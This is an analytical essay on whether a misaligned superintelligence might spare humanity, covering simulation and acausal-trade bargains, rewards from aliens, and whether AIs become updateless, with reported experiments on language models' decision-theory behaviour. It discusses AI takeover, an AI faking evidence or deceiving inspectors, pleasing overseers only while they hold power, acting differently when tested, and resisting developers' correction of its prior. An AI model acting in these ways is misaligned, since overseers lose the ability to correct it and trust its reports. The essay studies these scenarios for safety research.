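In *What if we make it think it's in a simulation?*, from the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares expect a clever AI to know when it has left a test environment that present-day humans built. That is a good reason not to rely on such tests. But it barely applies to simulators with the resources of many galaxies, and Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a superintelligence might worry a little about those.

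### Would the survivors pay?

Humans who survived would have a choice much like the AI's. Matolcsi wants to promise the payment now, while he is afraid that an AI will kill everyone he loves. If humanity succeeds, he will know that his friends are safe, and keeping the promise will mean giving up planets he could fill with happy people.

In the comments, Dai asked what could make such a promise binding on a person's later self. A child might vow to spend all his money on comic books and action figures if he ever became rich, but he would ignore the vow as an adult. Matolcsi replied that a rich adult probably would spend a hundred-millionth of his money on action figures if he had solemnly promised to. Dai objected that rich people care less about extra money partly because they run out of good uses for it, whereas future utilitarians would have a use for every planet.

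Someone then asked Dai how he could say this when updateless decision theory, which he had endorsed, tells people to keep such policies. Dai answered that he no longer fully endorsed the theory. He said that if his future self followed something like it, he would do so because he thought it was right, not because an earlier self had committed him to it.

The survivors wouldn't have to be updateless if they cared about people in other worlds and those worlds were real. But they might care more about other things. Soares guesses that one large universe full of people is worth more than twice as much as two universes half the size, because two people can have more fun together than in separate rooms. Matolcsi replies that many people would gladly give up a few planets to save an Earth, and could do so from their own share. He concedes that this trade is a bad deal for a total utilitarian, who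 wants as much happiness as possible and would give up ten planets to save one.

Sparing Earth can be worthwhile for the AI even if it isn't certain of being rewarded. In the example with 1,000 simulations and a 1% chance of success, a policy of sparing Earth earns 100 planets on average. If there is only a 50% chance that the survivors will go through with the plan, the average falls to 50, still far more than the single planet at stake.

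### Seventy-five coincidences

According to the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of the universe, called an Everett branch. If these branches exist, humans may survive in some and die in others. The survivors could then offer to make paperclips in their own branches if they predict that the AIs in the others will spare humanity. This is acausal trade, since the two sides can never communicate.

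A trade with survivors in other Everett branches could appeal to an evidential AI even after it has learned that it is real rather than simulated. Sparing Earth would be evidence that the survivors predicted it would do so and are making paperclips in their branches. The trade works only if the AI wants paperclips to exist in other branches as well as its own, and if the survivors have enough resources to make it worthwhile.

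Soares doubts that they would. Someone who gives humanity a 20% chance of survival may think that nearly all Everett branches go the same way, without knowing which way, rather than that humanity survives in 20% of them. If humanity could have survived only through 75 quantum coincidences, each with even odds, the surviving branches have $2^{-75}$ of the total weight, or about one part in $4 \times 10^{22}$. Soares calculated that the survivors would then struggle to get even one star for the others in exchange for everything they had. He later explained that he chose 75 because it is roughly the point where they could no longer get a star, not as an estimate of how close humanity is to success.

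Matolcsi and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thought the true weight must be much greater. Greenblatt pointed out that whether a particular person is born can depend on quantum chance. If Soares's life's work reduces the risk of an AI takeover by one part in 10 billion, then a single chance event that leads to the birth of someone equally useful must reduce it by roughly as much, which is vastly more than $2^{-75}$. Matolcsi argued that if Soares thinks his work makes a much smaller difference, he would do more good by fighting malaria.

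Soares replied that it can make sense to work on a problem whose outcome is already determined, as long as you don't know it. But he agreed that 75 coincidences would very likely be enough to save humanity if they could begin fifty years ago, because different people would have been born. He was much less hopeful about coincidences in the last few years before a takeover. Survivors whose history separated from ours long ago might also feel less attached to us, and would have many more doomed populations to choose from.

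Soares's distinction would matter more to an updating AI than to an updateless one. If an updating AI learns that humanity had almost no chance in any Everett branch, it will expect almost no payment. An updateless AI whose prior gave humanity a 20% chance will keep using that figure when it compares policies. It could therefore spare Earth in return for payments from human survivors, even though it now knows that they exist in almost no branches.

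Soares also objected that the survivors, who would have to choose which AIs to simulate, would waste nearly all their effort on AIs that never existed, because there are so many plausible histories. He withdrew this objection after Matolcsi argued, while the two were negotiating a bet on the question, that the simulators could look for a young civilisation in their own part of the universe that was about to build a misaligned AI, and simulate that AI. Soares still thinks the simulation is unnecessary in that case, since the simulators could show themselves and buy the humans from the AI. He also expects many such buyers to have purposes of their own, so humanity's future with them would be strange and not necessarily pleasant.

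### Rival offers and higher prices

The AI may imagine many other simulators, each with different wishes, and Matolcsi worries that it would then give up trying to please any of them. But simulators with no interest in how it treats Earth shouldn't affect its decision much. Suppose it thinks there is a 5% chance that it is in a simulation run by friendly humans, a 5% chance that it is real, and a 90% chance that its simulators are studying something else. Sparing Earth still has an expected gain of 0.5 planets and an expected loss of 0.05.

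Simulators who want Earth destroyed are a bigger problem. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the AI is in a simulation whose creators would give it ten planets for sparing Earth, and a 15% chance that it is in one whose creators would give it ten for destroying Earth. The expected net gain from sparing Earth is then $0.05 \times 10 = 0.5$ planets. There is a 65% chance that the AI is in the real world, where sparing Earth loses it one planet, so the expected loss is 0.65 planets and the AI won't spare Earth. Matolcsi thinks friendly descendants of humanity have at least as good a reason to simulate this period as hostile AIs do.

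Soares pointed out that AIs in other Everett branches could make offers too. An AI that wanted staples might promise two planets of paperclips for one planet of staples, which would compete with the humans' offer.

One commenter thought the AI could defeat the plan by conquering the universe and then simulating its younger self so many times that its younger self would almost certainly not be in a simulation run by humans. This shouldn't work for a paperclip maximiser. Its younger self could still gain the humans' reward, while a reward from its older self would only move planets from one paperclip maximiser to another. The approach might work better for an AI that wants to survive, because it could promise all its copies a long life. Matolcsi says he doesn't know how to reason about this, but he still thinks such an AI would spare Earth, because doing so would take few resources and would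 improve its chances if humans are running the simulation.

The survivors would also have to find something the AI wanted. Soares objected that they couldn't know whether the AI in another Everett branch liked paperclips or giant gold obelisks. Matolcsi doesn't consider this a serious difficulty, because they could find out by watching the AI in a simulation. An AI with goals that humans found horrifying would be a harder case. He wouldn't give it ten planets to pursue those goals, but would look for something else it valued as much. If the AI doubted that such an alternative existed, it would have no reason to spare Earth.

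By sparing Earth, the AI may give up far more than a planet. To expand quickly, it might want to cover Earth with factories for space probes. Leaving room for humans could slow it down, and the expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies out of reach. Matolcsi cites the philosopher Toby Ord's calculation that a year's delay loses about three galaxies, or one in 5 billion of those that are reachable. If alien civilisations are also expanding towards us, Matolcsi estimates that the loss could be as much as one part in 100 million.

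He thinks people would readily pay about a ten-millionth of humanity's resources to prevent everyone they know from dying. If the survivors paid that much in total and the AI lost a hundred-millionth by sparing Earth, the payment would again be ten times the loss, so the policy would be worthwhile for the AI if humanity's chance of success was above 1/11. The AI could also avoid some of the delay by building its factories on Mars.

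None of this would make the AI gentle while it was taking over. A tiny increase in its chance of winning the universe would be worth more to it than ten planets, so Matolcsi doesn't think his offer would stop it from using nuclear weapons if they made winning more likely. Billions of people might die even if humanity survived.

### A poor insurance deal

Greenblatt suggested that humans could share the cost with alien civilisations that run the same risk. Each would agree that, if it survived, it would pay the AIs that had spared their makers elsewhere. Soares put some illustrative numbers on this. Suppose each survivor contributes a millionth of its resources, one civilisation in a thousand survives, and the AIs demand a thousand times what they give up. A civilisation that lost control of its AI would then keep

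$$10^{-6} \times 10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} = 10^{-12}$$

of the resources it could have had, or one part in a trillion, which is easily enough for a planet.

Soares thinks other civilisations would be foolish to let humanity join. He compared humanity to a lifelong smoker with a grapefruit-sized tumour who applies to join an insurance pool against cancer. Greenblatt answered that the smoker would have wanted to join at ten, before he started smoking. Civilisations can all gain by making the agreement before they learn which of them are competent.

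According to Soares, a competent civilisation would notice that the deal was good only if it avoided thinking about its own competence. He compared this to a contract that becomes void if anyone reads the fine print. Such a civilisation could find better uses for its insurance money. For example, if a small group at home might release a dangerous AI, the civilisation could work out what that AI would want and offer it a trade directly.

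Like counterfactual mugging, the pool depends on people keeping to a policy after they learn whether they were lucky, when the policy was good before they knew. Greenblatt's answer works for civilisations that are as unsure of their own success as humanity is today, but it fails if most of the survivors were never in much doubt about theirs.

Civilisations may also find it hard to pool their risks. Soares wrote, in a comment summarising his position after a discussion mostly with Greenblatt, that failures seem to be correlated. If alignment is too difficult for any civilisation at humanity's level, they will all need rescuing and none will be able to offer an AI anything in return. Greenblatt guessed that even in the worst tenth of the cases where humanity fails, more than 0.1% of similar civilisations would survive, which he thought would be enough. Soares added that the survivors might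 decide to run simulations of the dead instead of compensating an AI for sparing them. People might then live on in some form, but the survivors would have given the AI no reason to preserve humanity on Earth.

### Showing aliens a living Earth

Aliens could also reward the AI directly if they met it. The economist Robin Hanson and his colleagues have suggested that we see no alien civilisations because the expanding ones are rare and so young that their light hasn't reached us. If they are right, an AI from Earth may eventually meet aliens as powerful as itself, who will want to know whether they can trust it.

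Chakrabarti (2025) makes this point in an open letter asking future AIs not to replace humanity. Chakrabarti suggests that sparing humans would help show aliens that the AI is trustworthy, and would require so little of the AI that even a small chance of meeting aliens would justify it. The letter revises one from 2023 whose four authors included Miller, Häggström and Yampolskiy, who wrote the paper on AIs that change their own goals.

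A living humanity could be useful evidence of how an AI treated its makers, because the AI can show it to aliens without letting them read its code, which might expose weaknesses. But if two superintelligences can safely inspect each other's minds, as Yudkowsky and Soares think may be possible, neither has much need for such evidence. The aliens may also be misaligned AIs that killed their own makers and don't care what happened to humans.

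If sparing humans takes very little of an AI's resources, it may be only weak evidence that the AI isn't ruthless. A ruthless AI would also spare them if it expected to benefit from a good reputation, as a billionaire might give away a thousand dollars. Treating humans much more generously would be a more convincing signal, but the AI would need a bigger reward to make that worthwhile.

The AI could also cheat. In the earlier example, it had a 10% chance of meeting aliens whose trust was worth 60, so it had an expected 6 to gain from sparing humans and 5 to lose. Suppose it could instead kill them and fake evidence of a happy Earth, losing only 1. If nobody found out, it would come out ahead by 5 instead of 1. Sparing humans would be better only if the aliens could detect the fake more than two-thirds of the time. And if the aliens expected most AIs to cheat, they might ignore such evidence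 altogether, which would leave the AI no reason to provide it, real or fake.

Chakrabarti points out that aliens may have picked up decades of radio signals from Earth, or may be watching it now. They might then be able to tell the original humans from ones that the AI had created later as replacements. Checking the humans' welfare would be harder. An AI might keep people alive in misery and alter their brains so that they looked happy. An honest AI could invite inspectors and keep durable records, but a cleverer AI could deceive the inspectors too.

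Even an honest AI loses this reason to spare humans once it learns that it is alone in the part of the universe it can reach. An updateless AI would then stop sparing them too, unless somebody would have rewarded it for being willing to spare humans when nobody was watching.

Acausal trade can continue after this discovery. Suppose a civilisation is too far away to ever exchange signals with Earth. It wants AIs everywhere to spare their makers, and it makes paperclips for those it predicts will do so. An evidential AI that wants paperclips anywhere in the universe has a reason to spare humans as long as it believes this civilisation exists, but loses that reason if it learns otherwise. An updateless AI may still keep the policy if, under its prior, the civilisation was likely enough to exist and would make enough paperclips.

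The AI couldn't cheat this civilisation with faked evidence, because the civilisation never sees evidence from Earth. The civilisation has to predict what the AI will do, including whether it would kill everyone and fake the pictures. That may require enormous computing power and a good idea of what kinds of AI other civilisations build. Chakrabarti imagines that surviving humans in other Everett branches could create many AIs like the one reading the letter. The humans would find out what those AIs wanted, and provide it only if the AIs would have kept humanity alive.

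The letter also gives the AI a reason that doesn't depend on aliens. To settle distant stars, it will have to create other agents and send them too far away to control, because its orders can't travel faster than light. Their goals may drift from its own, and some may one day be strong enough to harm it. Chakrabarti suggests that by sparing humans, the AI could help establish a norm against killing one's creators, which might protect it from the agents it creates. But if it could build agents that reliably stayed loyal, it wouldn't need the norm.

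## Would advanced AI systems be updateless?

Suppose an AI is certain that humans are useless and that nobody will reward it for sparing them. If it doesn't care about humans, hasn't bound itself to spare them and isn't resolute, it will keep sparing them only if it is updateless. It might be updateless because training rewarded that way of deciding, because it examined and changed how it makes decisions, or because its developers designed it that way.

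### Training that compares whole policies

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a score, and is adjusted to score higher. Suppose developers train many versions of an AI on counterfactual mugging and keep those with the highest average score over thousands of episodes, or complete runs of the task. Versions that pay $100 after tails receive $10,000 after heads, so they average $4,950 an episode. Versions that refuse average nothing, so the developers keep the ones that pay.

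These versions don't need to know any decision theory, because the developers have compared policies across both outcomes of the toss, which is what an updateless agent does for itself. But both outcomes have to occur in training. If the coin landed tails in every episode, the versions that refuse would score higher.

Most training doesn't keep or discard whole versions. A common alternative, the policy gradient method, makes the actions a system took more likely if the episode went well and less likely if it went badly. Suppose the system pays with probability $\theta$ and Omega predicts this accurately. Its average score is

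$$0.5 \times 10{,}000\,\theta - 0.5 \times 100\,\theta = 4{,}950\,\theta,$$

so it would do best to pay every time. After heads, though, the system does nothing and Omega simply hands over the money. It pays only in episodes where paying loses $100. The simplest form of the method therefore responds only to the second term and teaches the system to refuse.

The result changes if Omega makes its prediction by running the system, and training counts that run's answer as one of the episode's actions. The first term then counts too, and the system learns to pay. Developers could easily set up training this way for technical reasons, without thinking about decision theory.

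### Learners that value single actions

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies value-based learners, which estimate how much reward each action brings in each situation and mostly take the action with the highest estimate.

In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box is worth 5 and the opaque box is worth 10 if it is full. The predictor knows the probability $p$ that the system will take only the opaque box, and fills that box with the same probability. The system's average reward is $5 + 5p$, which is highest, at 10, if it always takes only the opaque box. But whatever $p$ is, taking both boxes brings 5 more than taking one. A learner that keeps trying both actions will discover this. If it settles on a policy, that policy will be to take both boxes, for a reward of 5.

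Bell and colleagues proved that such a learner can settle only on a ratifiable policy, meaning that each action it takes is the best one available given that it has that policy. In some problems the learner never settles on a policy. A learner that stops experimenting early can keep taking one box because it never finds out that taking both would bring more reward.

The same reasoning applies to the running example, in which a perfect predictor gives the AI 30. After the AI finds humans useless, sparing them brings −5 and not sparing them brings 0, whatever its policy. A value-based learner that keeps experimenting can therefore settle only on "preserve only if useful". It averages 19, although it could have averaged 21.

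Driverless cars could have a similar problem. Suppose a company has its cars drive carefully on randomly chosen days and aggressively on the rest. Other drivers don't know which to expect, and careful driving may do better in the trial. If the company then makes its cars always drive carefully, some drivers will cut in front of them once this is known, so the policy will turn out worse than expected from the trial.

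Bell and colleagues left policy gradient methods to later work. They also mentioned learning to predict the value of whole policies, which would in principle avoid the problem, but said it wasn't clear how practical this was. Later that year, *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) described environments that hold a copy of the agent and run it to see what it would have done after a different history. Developers could use this method to build a simple Omega in software.

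### From training tasks to humanity

Even if an AI learned to pay in every training episode, it might not spare useless humans. It could have learned to pay whenever somebody describes a game with a predictor, to do whatever earns the most over many repetitions, or to follow the policy that is best by its prior. All three rules lead to the same behaviour in training, but only the last clearly requires the AI to keep sparing useless humans.

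An AI in training faces the mugging thousands of times, and a version that pays collects the $10,000 in other episodes. But the choice of whether to preserve humanity may come only once, and developers can't let the AI get it wrong and then correct it. They could simulate the choice, but the AI might behave differently if it realised that the humans weren't real.

Most training tasks also give an AI no incentive to become updateless. When it fixes a program or proves a theorem, its reward doesn't depend on what it would have done if the task had been different. As long as that is true, an updating agent does just as well as an updateless one.

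Many AIs also learn from an overseer who scores what they do. Oesterheld (2019) pointed out that two decision theories are then involved, the one the AI uses to get a high score and the one the overseer uses to judge how good an action was. An overseer who judges the mugging after the coin lands tails, and considers only what happens from then on, will give paying a low score. Human overseers would give sparing humans a high score because they want to live. An AI trained this way might come to value human life, or it might only learn to please its overseers while they have power over it, but in either case it wouldn't be updateless.

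### What language models say and do

In 2024, Oesterheld and colleagues published a dataset of questions about Newcomb-like problems for testing language models. Some questions ask what a particular theory recommends, while others ask what the model itself would do. Models that did better on the first kind tended to give answers more in line with evidential decision theory on the second. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic found a similar pattern when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.7.

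But an evidential agent isn't necessarily updateless. An evidential agent that updates takes one box in Newcomb's problem and refuses to pay Omega after tails. Emery Cooper, who worked on the dataset, looked at 17 questions on which Opus 4.7 didn't fully agree with the evidential answer. Only two of them distinguished evidential agents that update from those that don't, which is far too few to tell which kind Opus 4.7 resembles.

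Some questions also measure other things. One asks whether an AI assistant must warn its user that a program she has written will train an agent to behave more like a causal decision theorist than an evidential one. Opus 4.7 said no all four times, which counts as the causal answer. But as Cooper noted, a model might say no for reasons unrelated to the decision theory it prefers.

Kundu and colleagues instead had nine models play the prisoner's dilemma and told them how similar they were to the other player, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. They collected ten answers from each model at each level. When they didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected essentially every time.

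| Model | Effect of the stated similarity |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Never cooperated at 0%, and always cooperated by somewhere between 60% and 80% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Defected at every level |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperated most at 80% similarity (70% of the time), and not at all at 100% |
| GPT-4o | Mixed both actions at every level, cooperating slightly more as similarity rose |

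The models' written reasoning was mostly about their own payoffs. When the other player was very similar to them, they often argued that it would probably make the same choice, so cooperating was in their own interest. GPT 5.4 mini tended to treat the other player's choice as something it couldn't affect, as a causal agent would.

Some of the models cooperated for poor reasons. The researchers sometimes told them that the similarity score came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses, which have no bearing on how another player will choose. Gemini and Claude still cooperated more when the score was high. DeepSeek and Gemma usually recognised that the score was meaningless, but they still cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when it was 100%. It would be hard to bargain with an AI that reasoned like this, because an irrelevant detail might change what it did.

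The game doesn't test updatelessness either. The model chooses before learning what the other player did, so cooperating could still benefit it. An evidential agent that updates would cooperate too. The payoffs are also just numbers in a prompt, and the model loses nothing it needs by choosing badly.

It is therefore still unclear whether any current model is updateless. A better test would give an AI a limited computing budget for a task it was trying to complete. The testers would explain that there had been a 20% chance of winning extra computing time, but that an AI could win only if it would give up 5 units of its budget after losing. They would then tell the AI that it had lost and ask for the 5 units.

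An updateless AI would pay if the prize had been 30 units, because its expected gain of 6 was more than its expected loss of 4, but it would refuse if the prize had been 15 units, because its expected gain was then only 3. An updating AI would refuse in both cases, and an AI that was merely obliging would pay in both. Even an AI that passed this test might behave differently when humanity's survival was at stake, especially if it had guessed that it was being tested.

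### Could an AI reason its way there?

A capable AI might become updateless by thinking about how it makes decisions. If it would prefer its later self to use a different decision rule, it has a reason to change its rule. It might keep making changes until it reached a rule it preferred to keep. Agents that follow causal or evidential decision theory often prefer to change their rule. If updateless agents don't, capable AIs may tend to become updateless.

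Demski and colleagues sketch a proof that an updateless agent which chooses its whole policy at once never strictly prefers to modify itself. Suppose such a robot is considering rewiring itself so that it will spare humans tomorrow. It could instead pretend to rewire itself and then spare them anyway. If its payoff depends only on its outward behaviour, both plans are worth the same. An updating robot might need the rewiring because it wouldn't spare humans if it had only pretended.

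The proof shows why an updateless agent would stay updateless, but not why an updating agent would become updateless. A causal agent that rewrote itself would still ignore predictions it could no longer influence. The proof also assumes that nobody rewards the agent for the act of rewriting itself, as Matolcsi's simulators might.

A powerful agent couldn't choose its whole policy at once, because it would have too many to compare. With 100 possible observations and two possible actions after each, there are $2^{100}$ policies, or about $10^{30}$. Dai's first version of updateless decision theory is more practical because it chooses one action at a time, but the actions it chooses may not work well together. Demski and colleagues imagine an agent that has to press a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times,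 $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects at each press that its other press will be red, it will press red both times and get only $5.

An agent like this might want to change how it decides. Demski and colleagues can show that it wouldn't, but only by assuming that it doesn't have such problems or that it can judge very accurately how good its later choices will be. They present these results as preliminary.

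Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, questions whether capable AIs would become so consistent. He examines the argument that AIs as capable as humans will act as if they were maximising expected utility. According to this argument, somebody could lead an agent with inconsistent preferences through a series of trades certain to leave it worse off, and a capable AI wouldn't let this happen.

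Bales thinks an AI would gain less by removing every inconsistency than the argument suggests. An inconsistency does no harm if nobody exploits it, and people usually exploit each other in other ways, such as lying or making threats. Becoming more consistent also takes effort and computing power that could be better used elsewhere. Company boards often vote by majority, which can lead a board to prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, yet companies that decide this way survive in very competitive markets. Bales also doubts that AIs would rewrite themselves to avoid being exploited.

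He does think that efforts to make AIs more capable will push them closer to maximising expected utility, especially in situations they often face or where somebody is likely to exploit them. The choice of whether to preserve useless humans is unlikely to be one of these. Before the AI learns whether humans are useful, it would gain only 2 by becoming an agent that always preserves them. If working this out and changing itself used up 3, it would do better to stay as it was. An AI that expected to deal with many predictors would have more reason to change.

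Even an AI that perfectly maximised expected utility might not be updateless, because it could calculate expected utility using either its prior or its latest beliefs. Bales also points out that any behaviour can count as maximising expected utility if we choose the right utilities. If we saw an AI sparing humans who were no longer useful to it, we could describe it as an updateless agent keeping its policy of preserving them, or as an updating agent that liked having humans around.

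### Could developers build it in?

Developers could try to make an AI updateless deliberately, for example by having it keep counting the value of branches it has ruled out. In the running example, "always preserve" is worth 21 in advance, with 25 coming from the branch where humans are useful and −4 from the branch where they are useless. An AI that kept counting the 25 after learning that humans were useless would still prefer this policy to "preserve only if useful", which is worth 19.

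In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a simple agent that uses a related idea. The agent considers several models of the world and picks the action with the best worst-case result. When it rules out a branch, it stores that branch's value and includes it in later calculations. It made the more profitable choice in Newcomb's problem.

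However, the agent isn't updateless if it has a single set of exact probabilities, because its rule then reduces to ordinary updating. In that case, it would presumably stop sparing useless humans in the running example. Aryal and colleagues describe their agent as a proof of concept, and it handles only problems in which its situation stays the same from one choice to the next.

Developers of language models might instead try to change an existing model's behaviour, for example by adding a steering vector, a fixed pattern of numbers, to its internal activity as it runs. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) covers behaviours including a tendency to take one box, which it describes as trusting predictors and caring about long-term results. An evidential agent that updates could also fit that description, so developers who wanted an updateless AI would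 need to aim for something more specific.

They would also have to decide which evidence the AI should ignore. Demski and colleagues consider a mugging in which Omega's coin may be biased and the agent watches some practice tosses first. If Omega asks what the agent would have done after seeing those same tosses, the agent should use them to estimate the bias. If Omega averages over all the tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore the ones it saw.

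Suppose, similarly, that a survey lowers the AI's estimate that humans are useful from 0.2 to 0.1, before it learns for certain that they are useless. If the payer asks what an AI that had seen this survey would do, the AI should use 0.1, and it needn't follow the policy of sparing useless humans. But if the payer averages over everything the survey might have found, the AI should use 0.2 and follow the policy. Developers would therefore need to build an AI that could work out what each payer was asking. Demski and colleagues don't yet know how to extend this approach to an agent that is still working out the consequences of what it knows.

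Updatelessness could also make it harder for developers to correct a mistaken prior. Suppose they give an updateless AI a prior of 0.1 that humans will be useful, then realise it should have been 0.2 and try to change it. The change could save humanity, because the AI would switch from "preserve only if useful" to "always preserve". But under the AI's existing prior, the first policy has an expected value of 9.5 and the second has an expected value of 8, so the AI would give up as much as 1.5 to prevent the change.

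If the developers had started with a prior of 0.2 and later tried to lower it to 0.1, the AI would have a similar reason to resist, and humans might be safer if it succeeded. But the developers would have to get the prior right before they switched the AI on, when its beliefs might still be poorly informed. They would also be relying on someone to reward the AI for preserving humanity, and that someone might not exist. If they could control an AI's reasoning this precisely, they might do better to make it value human survival for its own sake.
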